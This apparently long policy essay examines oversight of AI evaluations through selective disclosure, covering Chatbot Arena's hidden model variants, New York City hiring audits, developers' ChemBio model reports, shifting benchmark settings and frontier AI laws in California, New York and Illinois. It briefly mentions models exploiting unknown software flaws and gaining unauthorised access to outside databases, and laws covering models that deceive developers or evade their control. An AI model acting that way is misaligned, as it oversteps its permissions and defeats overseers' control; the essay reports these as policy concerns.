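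Sponsors have had little reason to fear the law. The enforcement table on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists eight formal notices since 2021 and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports letters to two more companies in October. According to Turner and colleagues, the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law by 2022 but had not done so. In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily.

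When a sponsor doesn't report the results of a registered trial, it is hard to tell why, because many sponsors fail to report for mundane reasons. This weakens the pressure to report that a register should create even without fines. By Dye's reasoning, silence should look suspicious once everyone knows that a trial took place. DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for drug and device companies as for universities, hospitals and other sponsors outside industry and government, and about twelve times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. Much of the silence therefore probably comes from small institutions that lack the staff or neglect to report, and a company's silence about a failed trial can look the same as theirs.

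This weakens the case for having an overseer of AI evaluations simply confirm that tests took place and rely on suspicion of developers who don't publish their results. Such oversight works better if developers with nothing to hide publish promptly, and they may need an enforced deadline to do so. The register was still useful, because without its list of trials DeVito and colleagues could not have counted the missing results.

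### Laws that required a plan but no cuts in pollution

Massachusetts passed the Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989. Residents of Woburn had blamed toxic waste for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases, and by the late 1980s an activist group looked likely to win outright bans on many chemicals. Industry negotiated a planning law instead. According to *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006), firms must trace how toxic chemicals move through their plants, write a plan for using less of them and report on their planning to the state. A state-authorised planner must certify that the plan is rigorous. The law does not require firms to carry out their plans, and it sets no targets for individual firms.

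The planner therefore reviews the method but has no say over the outcome. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) notes that regulators find it hard to tell whether a firm is planning responsibly. But researchers could use the government's public Toxics Release Inventory to find out whether the laws worked. It lists the toxic chemicals that plants release each year, which a separate federal law has required them to report since the late 1980s.

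Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used this register to study 14 states that adopted planning laws in the 1990s. Bennear compared changes at plants subject to the laws with changes at plants that were not, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. The comparison group was essential because reported releases fell by more than 45% nationwide between 1988 and 1994, and a researcher looking only at the 14 states could have attributed that decline to their laws.

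Plants subject to the planning laws cut their total releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to practice source reduction, which means changing a process so that it creates less waste. This is good evidence that requiring firms to plan can change what they do, even when they don't have to carry out the plan.

There are two reasons for caution. First, states chose whether to pass these laws, and a state with activists strong enough to threaten a ban may also have pressured polluters in other ways. Second, firms report the figures in the register themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution planning, points out that closer monitoring could make reported releases go up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. For example, a plant that used to understate its releases might start reporting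 them accurately and appear to be getting dirtier.

The public register may have influenced companies' behavior as well as measured the effect. Coglianese and Nash describe managers who were shocked to find their companies near the top of the government's list of polluters and began to set goals and train staff. Plants in both of Bennear's groups had to report to the register, so the comparison shows what a planning law added when the results were already public, but not what the same law would have achieved if nobody outside the plant had known how much it released.

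### What does not carry over to AI

In all three fields, reviewing the method worked when the results had to be published later or when somebody could check them elsewhere. When sponsors could choose whether to publish, a large share of the results never appeared. Overseers of AI evaluations could only partly copy the successful arrangements, because AI developers can hide results more easily than psychologists, drug companies and factories can.

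A journal can promise to publish a study before it sees the results, because publication shouldn't depend on them. That promise removes the researchers' main reason to distort their findings. A developer, however, usually wants to release its model, and no sensible overseer would promise to allow the release regardless of what the virus test finds. The overseer could offer leniency, as the aviation regulator does to pilots who report their own mistakes, but a developer facing an expensive delay would still have some reason to hide a bad result.

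AI products also change much faster than drugs. Doctors may prescribe an antidepressant for decades, so a result published a year late is still useful to them, but an AI developer may have replaced its model by then. The drug on sale is normally the one the company tested, whereas a developer may retrain a model between the test and the release, or change the software around it afterwards. A plan for testing AI is also harder to fix in advance. Registered reports allow only minor changes, but the AI Security Institute can't settle its final prompts until it has access to the model. A similar scheme for AI would have to allow larger changes during the test, record each one, and produce results within days or weeks.

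The developer also has more roles than anyone in the other fields, since it usually builds the model, pays for the tests and judges the results. Drug companies pay for their own trials too, but the FDA decides whether the drug can go on sale. Another laboratory can repeat a psychology experiment if the finding seems doubtful, whereas outsiders can't repeat a test on an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access. A model's dangerous abilities also leave no trace outside the company before release, unlike factory chemicals that reach a river.

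Finally, researchers discovered selective publication by looking at large numbers of studies. A 96% success rate across 152 papers is hard to believe, and the antidepressant comparison drew on 74 trials. An AI overseer may have only a handful of tests from each developer, and the tests change from one model to the next. If an honest developer would pass nine tests out of ten, it would pass five in a row 59% of the time. An overseer who heard about five passes and no failures would therefore learn very little about whether the developer was hiding failures.

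## Selective disclosure in AI: a chatbot leaderboard, hiring audits and model reports

A few collections of AI test results are large enough for outsiders to look for the kind of selective publication that researchers found in medicine. They come from a leaderboard that ranks chatbots, a New York City law on hiring software, and the reports that developers publish with new models. In each case, outsiders could read at least part of the method, but someone with a stake in the results controlled which ones were published.

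| What the public could see | Plan | Method | Raw results | Summary | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, early 2025 | Policy on testing unreleased models | Yes | Some of the votes | Scores of released models only | The ranking |
| New York hiring audits | No record of who decided they were covered | City's formula; other details vary | No | If the employer posts it | None required |
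| Developers' model reports, spring 2025 | In part | In part | No | Yes | Yes |

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and its opponents' strength. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the contests between them, ignoring ties.

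Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on 2 million of these contests. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer whose own models compete on the site. Between January and March 2025, the team sampled about 5,800 contests and traced the anonymous models in them to their makers. Meta was testing 27 private models shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google was testing 10. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for tasks involving images. The site published a score only for the version that a company chose to release.

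Singh and colleagues tested whether a developer could benefit from luck on the real site, as with repeated runs of the virus test. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had been candidates for release. Those scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

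The gap between the identical copies is no bigger than chance would produce. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, and two identical models measured with that much error would differ by about 12 points on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes much the same point. But a developer who can publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one still benefits from chance.

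The two sides disagree about how large that benefit is. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests up to 50 variants and publishes the best. Their paper reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 variants in another. LMArena replied that the gain depended entirely on how far apart the simulated variants were, and that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

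The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains most of the difference. The operators simulated identical models, so their simulation measured only luck. Singh and colleagues let the variants differ in quality, so some of the gain in their simulation came from finding a better model. The operators see nothing wrong with that, since one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

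This defence is reasonable if a model that does better on the Arena is better in general, but Singh and colleagues found that developers can improve Arena performance without much improvement elsewhere. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Those differences are a good reason not to expect an equal gain on the Arena itself, but they don't show that the model improved in general. Singh and colleagues also noted that the model on the leaderboard wasn't guaranteed to be the one the public could use.

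"The Leaderboard Illusion" called LMArena's testing policy undisclosed. LMArena answered that it had published the policy in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison was unimpressed by the last point, because the developer can look at the scores before choosing which model to release.

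LMArena announced some changes. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the site would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes would reduce an advantage gained by luck but not remove it. If the site weights all votes equally, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would cut an 11-point advantage to a little under 7. A developer that tested exactly ten models would avoid the label. The announcement didn't include the change that Singh and colleagues wanted most, which was to publish every submitted score permanently.

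An overseer who read only the site's rules could have spotted the loophole and estimated how much luck could raise a score, but would not have learned that Meta was testing 27 variants. Singh and colleagues needed data from the contests to find that out. They never saw the 27 scores, so they could not calculate how much Meta gained.

The number of variants alone isn't enough to correct for the selection, either. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many hidden variants there would have to be before luck could explain a published lead. That number depends on how similar the variants are, because near-copies tend to get the same questions right and so offer fewer chances of a lucky score. In their examples, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Similarity is also hard to judge from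 outside. For one family of models, the correlation between variants was 0.90 when Yang and Chen pooled all the questions, but 0.46 when they weighted them as a leaderboard would.

A method-only overseer could demand a log of runs without scores, but that log would therefore support only a rough correction. The overseer could be cautious and treat every run as independent, though this would mean rejecting some valid results.

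Yang and Chen also checked the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed sets of questions. Hidden selection matters most for leads that would otherwise be convincing, and this leaderboard had hardly any. Of 394 cases in which one model ranked just above another, 391 had a lead too small to be statistically significant even if nobody had hidden anything. One of the other three would lose its significance if the developer had secretly tried three or more variants.

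### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audit results, but leaves them to decide whether it applies to them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use certain automated hiring tools unless the tools have had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. Employers must also notify applicants, and the auditor must be independent of the employer.

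The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. An employer who complies with Local Law 144 by posting a low ratio therefore gives regulators and rejected applicants evidence to use under anti-discrimination law.

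The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders cannot easily check whether an employer uses a tool in any of these ways.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for audits a few months after the law took effect. They trained 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

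An employer with no audit on its website has not necessarily broken the law. It may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover the way it uses one, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have paid for an audit and decided to hide it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that answered said the law did not apply to them.

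Not posting an audit does an employer little harm because, as with unreported drug trials, there are many innocent explanations for the silence. Posting one can lead to a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, and point out that a discrimination case can cost much more.

Some evidence suggests that employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, although people in the auditing industry had told researchers that many hiring tools, perhaps most, score below that level. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

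The auditors' accounts are the best of this evidence. The small number of low ratios, nine out of 386, is weaker evidence of withholding than it looks, because each report contains many ratios. The 386 came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they fall at random, about half of all reports would contain at least one. Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 116 audits, running to November 2024, and found a ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. So employers do post audits with unflattering numbers, but it is impossible to estimate from those audits how many others they withhold.

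The posted audits also had faults that anyone who read the methods could find. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In another audit, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate. The rules let employers rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

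Another common fault was missing information about applicants. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the auditors left those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the extreme case where all the omitted applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined, and 28% if they had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants. A method reviewer could have objected to leaving people out, but needed the counts to see how much this affected the ratios.

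In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of enforcement that called the city's system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main findings. The city department had checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department was relying mostly on complaints from the public, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department.

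The 32 companies were also an odd sample. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out audits under the law, reports that the department chose the companies from researchers' lists of those that had published audits. The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it could hardly have found any without checking employers that had disclosed nothing.

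The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and review posted audits more closely. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, which is the change most likely to reach silent employers. The department may still be getting tougher in general. In a November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff.

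Anyone could have seen from the law that employers could opt themselves out, and could have found the random scores by reading the audits' methods. But finding withheld audits requires a list of the tools in use, like the register that lets researchers count unreported drug trials. The city has neither such a list nor a central collection of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file their audits with the enforcing agency and keep old ones available. They had seen companies replace the previous year's audit by posting a new one at the same web address.

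### Developers' reports on their own models

When AI developers release a model, they often publish a report, also called a system card or model card, that includes results from their safety tests. Outsiders get the summary, the conclusion and as much of the method as the developer chooses to describe.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the parts of these reports that deal with chemical and biological weapons. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover the danger each test relates to, how the developer built and graded the test, how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's abilities, the model's performance, the comparison with humans, and the interpretation of the results.

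Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. For most of the tests, two analysts scored the report separately and then settled their differences with a third. The developers could object before the scores were final.

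No report did well on its own. For their best-documented tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. But the developers left out different things, so each could have improved its report considerably by copying the others. Of the 23 criteria in the combined comparison, 16 were at least partly met by at least one developer. On the virology test, for example, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human experts' scores.

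None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The last omission is a gap in the plan. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower risk rating. OpenAI kept its thresholds internal, as it later did with gpt-oss.

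Reed and colleagues give two examples of how much such omissions can hide. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was better than its predecessors but not whether it was capable enough to be a concern. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had.

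The other example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which closely resembles the invented virus test. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, which suggested that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at this task. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have been too close to the ceiling to show the improvement.

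A method reviewer who knew the subject might have warned that choosing a single answer was too easy, but the warning would have been a guess until somebody ran both models on the harder version. Similarly, a method reviewer could have asked for Gemini's missing human baseline, but would have needed the model's results to learn that it was matching or beating experts.

These reports are old, and all three developers have released several newer models. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and California has since made some reporting compulsory. The sample was also small, and another team could reasonably have scored some criteria differently.

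They suggest a use for method review that fits these reports rather well. Developers would publish as much about their elicitation as they safely can and show the rest to an independent reviewer, who would state publicly whether the elicitation followed good practice. The reviewer's job would be close to method-only oversight, but the scores would already be public, so readers could consider them together with the reviewer's statement.

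### Test settings that change from one report to the next

Readers also use these reports to judge how fast models are improving, which requires the tests to stay the same. Often they don't. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was for a long time the usual measure of coding ability. Anthropic changed the way it ran the test several times:

| Model | Tasks | Settings Anthropic reported |
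|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 of 500 | Three tools, including one for planning |
| Claude 4 | All 500 | No planning tool; extended reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | All 500 | Apparently as for Claude 4; average of 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All 500 | Reasoning on; average of 25 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | All 500 | Maximum reasoning effort; average of 5 trials |

OpenAI was more consistent. It used the same 477 tasks from o3-mini onwards and, where it described its settings, averaged four trials. But that made its scores hard to compare with Anthropic's. Google averaged ten trials for Gemini 3. OpenAI's settings varied more on AIME, a mathematics competition. For o1, it took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. For o3 it used 8 answers, and for GPT-5 it allowed the model to use tools. OpenAI warned readers not to compare scores with tools directly with scores without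 them.

Some of these changes matter more than others. Averaging more trials only makes a score steadier, so the move from 5 trials to 25 and back is fairly harmless. Leaving out tasks can matter more. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full 500, depending on how it did on the missing 23, and the difference between successive models is sometimes smaller than that range. Extra tools or longer reasoning can raise the score of an unchanged model, which readers may then mistake for a better one.

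Developers can have innocent reasons for such changes. If a fault spoils some of the trials in the hectic weeks before a release, staff may report the rest instead of delaying the launch. Keeping the old settings may also understate the ability of a new model that needs different tools. But outsiders can't tell an innocent change from one that a developer chose after seeing which settings gave the better number.

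Method-only oversight would work better here than in any of the other cases. An overseer could compare the specifications for two successive tests and see every change without knowing any scores. The overseer could also ask the developer to explain a change before running the new test. To establish how much a change affected the score, the developer would have to run the new model under the old settings as well and show somebody both scores.

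## California's frontier AI law and the state laws that followed

In the spring of 2025, AI developers could decide whether to publish a report on a new model and what to put in it. Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish one. Developers must disclose how they plan to assess risks and summarise what they find, but the state has no general right to see the evidence behind the summaries.

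### What developers must disclose

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law. The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer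 or user. The invented virus test would therefore count as an assessment of catastrophic risk.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses them, and its use of outside assessors. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

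The law lets the developer choose the thresholds and the tests. It doesn't require outside assessment, although Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists independent assessments among the things a framework must include. The developer only has to describe its approach to using third parties. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate".

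When a large developer releases a new model or a substantially modified one, it must publish a transparency report. Much of the required content is basic, such as the release date and supported languages. But the report must also summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can meet the requirement by publishing this information in a system card.

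A model can also be dangerous before release, while only the developer's staff are using it. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's open-records law.

| Duty or protection in SB 53 | What it reveals | Who receives it |
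|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The plan, and the method in outline | The public |
| Report on each new model | A summary of assessments and their results | The public |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | A summary | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report of a critical safety incident | A short statement of what happened | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Disclosure by an employee | Whatever the employee knows, possibly including raw results | Attorney General or a federal authority, among others |

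The state is likely to get raw results only if an employee discloses them, which no employee is required to do. The law gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to request the full assessment behind a summary, though the European Union's regulator has a similar power. California's Attorney General could seek the assessment through an investigation or a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect something.

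### Following a bad result through the law

Suppose the company behind the virus model is a large frontier developer. The model's official score is 52%, below the 60% threshold. But an employee has noticed the refusals and worked out that the model got 65% of the questions it answered right.

The developer does not have to include the 60% figure in its published framework. It might write only that it adds safeguards when a model's abilities are comparable to an expert's, which leaves it free to decide later how to count refusals.

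The report on the new model must summarise the results. The developer could print both percentages, print 52% alone, or write that the model did worse than experts. The law has no rules about refusals, elicitation or the number of runs. It encourages but does not require developers to follow industry best practice in these reports.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The developer could try to redact the 65% as a trade secret, but it would be simpler to leave the figure out of the summary. The redaction rules apply to material removed from a document, so the developer would not have to explain the omission, and nothing in the law would require it to keep the figure.

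The state would not receive a separate report of the result. If the company's staff were also using the model, a quarterly summary might cover it but could also omit the 65%. A high score does not count as a critical safety incident either. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

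The state's best case would rest on the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knew about the 65% but reported only that its model did worse than experts might well be breaking this rule. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that had never examined the refusals would have a better defence than one that had examined them and kept quiet. This gives developers a slight incentive not to look. If the developer also released the model without the safeguards promised in its framework, it would be breaking the duty to follow the framework.

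Enforcing SB 53 would still require someone to discover violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance."

The most likely source is an employee. The law protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes the person who noticed the refusals. That person could give the Attorney General evidence that the developer had broken the law, and the developer could not lawfully retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

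The legislature removed contractors from these protections before passing the bill. If the virologists who set the human baseline were contractors, the protections would not cover them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Employees in other jobs can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations.

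An outsider might also discover the problem by getting around the released model's refusals and asking it similar questions, but by then anyone with bad intentions could do the same.

If the Attorney General sued and won, the developer would pay at most $1 million per violation, which a company with revenues of $500 million a year takes in about every 18 hours. Suppose adding safeguards would delay the release at a cost of $20 million, and there is a 10% chance of anyone discovering the omission. Even with the maximum fine for both a misleading report and a broken framework, the expected penalty is only $200,000. The fine therefore adds little to the developer's other reasons to be honest, such as bad publicity and other lawsuits, which could cost far more. Smaller frontier developers are also forbidden to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large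 ones.

### How the audit requirement came and went

An independent auditor with access to the transcripts could have found the 65% without a whistleblower. California's legislature twice considered requiring such audits.

A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party audits and a way to shut models down, and imposed liability for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Lawfare, he shared the bill's aim but objected to a blanket restriction that didn't fit the pace of technological change. He then asked a group of researchers and policy experts for recommendations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they produced in response, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify".

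Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used that report to expand SB 53 in July 2025, as his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then approved, by 10 votes to 0, a version that required independent audits from 2030. When the bill came back to the committee in September, it no longer required the audits. The committee's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), attributes this and other cuts to an effort "to address opposition concerns".

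Many of the other cuts reduced what outsiders would learn or what developers risked by misleading them. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Developers would provide confidential summaries of their assessments of models in internal use, instead of disclosing the assessments publicly. The bill gained an exemption for good-faith statements, and several kinds of incident now counted only if someone was harmed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, while several trade associations opposed it or wanted further amendments. Governor Newsom signed it that month, and ARI quotes him as saying that it "does a little, not enough."

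California has been moving back towards audits since then. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two more laws. SB 813 creates a group of auditors with government credentials, whom developers may hire. If someone sues over harm from the model, a court may take the audit into account. From 2029, AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and reporting. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

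In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up the audit laws and recommend whether to make independent verification mandatory, with auditors working inside the companies as one option. A bill called the Assure Act would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

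### The case for a light law

The main reason to let developers choose their own tests, as is usual with management-based regulation, is that the technology changes faster than rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes a related evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 gathers evidence first and lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions.

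The law also makes developers' voluntary promises binding. A developer that quietly skips a test described in its framework can now be fined, whereas before it risked only embarrassment. Every large developer must also report something about its results, so an honest developer no longer competes with rivals that publish nothing.

A developer that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. Coglianese and Lazer described this danger in other industries, where firms may write whichever plan is cheapest to follow. The duty to publish and justify changes makes it harder for developers to weaken an existing framework unnoticed, but it doesn't stop them from writing a vague one at the start.

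Anyone who reads the frameworks can check some of this, such as whether a framework covers all ten subjects, whether its thresholds are specific enough to tell when a model has crossed them, and whether a new version has dropped a commitment.

The arguments for a light law give the state little reason not to look at the results. The developer has already written the full assessment, so sending it to the Office of Emergency Services would take little extra work. The office would need staff who could understand the assessments and protect them from hackers, which would be a real expense. The legislature found that publishing some of this information could threaten public safety, but the office could keep the assessments confidential, as it already must with the summaries.

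### The first year

Singer and colleagues published their study in November 2026, more than a year after Newsom signed the law. It is a sympathetic account by people close to the subject. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic.

They find documented cases of models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases, which were hypothetical risks when the law passed. They treat some basic questions about the law as still open, including which companies such policies should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

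Singer and colleagues say the approach empowers government to verify what companies claim about risks, whereas ARI finds no systematic way to verify those claims. The text of SB 53 mostly supports ARI. The state can punish a false claim once it has evidence, but it has no routine way to get that evidence. Singer and colleagues seem to accept that more is needed, since they recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

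The recommendation about incidents addresses a clear gap. If a model broke into an outside company's database, the developer would have to report it as a critical safety incident only if somebody was hurt, the damage reached the law's threshold for a catastrophe, or the model had deceived the developer in the way the law describes. Reports of such break-ins would help an overseer who can't see test results, because they show what a model did outside the tests.

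California has not yet published official figures on the law's first year. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for disclosures by employees. Both reports must leave out identifying details. The law does not require a public report on the quarterly summaries, so outsiders may never learn whether they contain anything useful.

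### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same size thresholds as California's and much the same duties. Illinois also added the audits that California had dropped.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Results in the report on a new model | Summary | Summary | Summary, in machine-readable form |
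| Who sets the schedule for internal-use summaries | Developer, if reasonable | Quarterly, unless the state agrees to another | Quarterly, unless the state agrees to another |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Who sees the full audit report | – | – | Auditor and developer; the state gets a redacted copy |
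| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Advocates had called for audits in New York, as they had in California, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that neither state's final law included them.

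The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires somewhat more detail than SB 53. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while SB 53 requires only a description of the developer's approach. The New York law has no whistleblower section of its own, which is a serious omission in a system that depends on summaries.

The most promising feature of New York's law is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and consider additional requirements for reporting or publication. The office might use this power to ask for scores, refusal rates or the number of runs. California's legislature rejected a much narrower power. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General update the law's definitions, but the final version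 leaves that to the legislature. Nobody yet knows how much New York's office will require, and a developer might challenge a demand for raw results as exceeding the office's authority under the law.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. From 2028, the law requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complied with the rules on frameworks, reports and false statements. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings.

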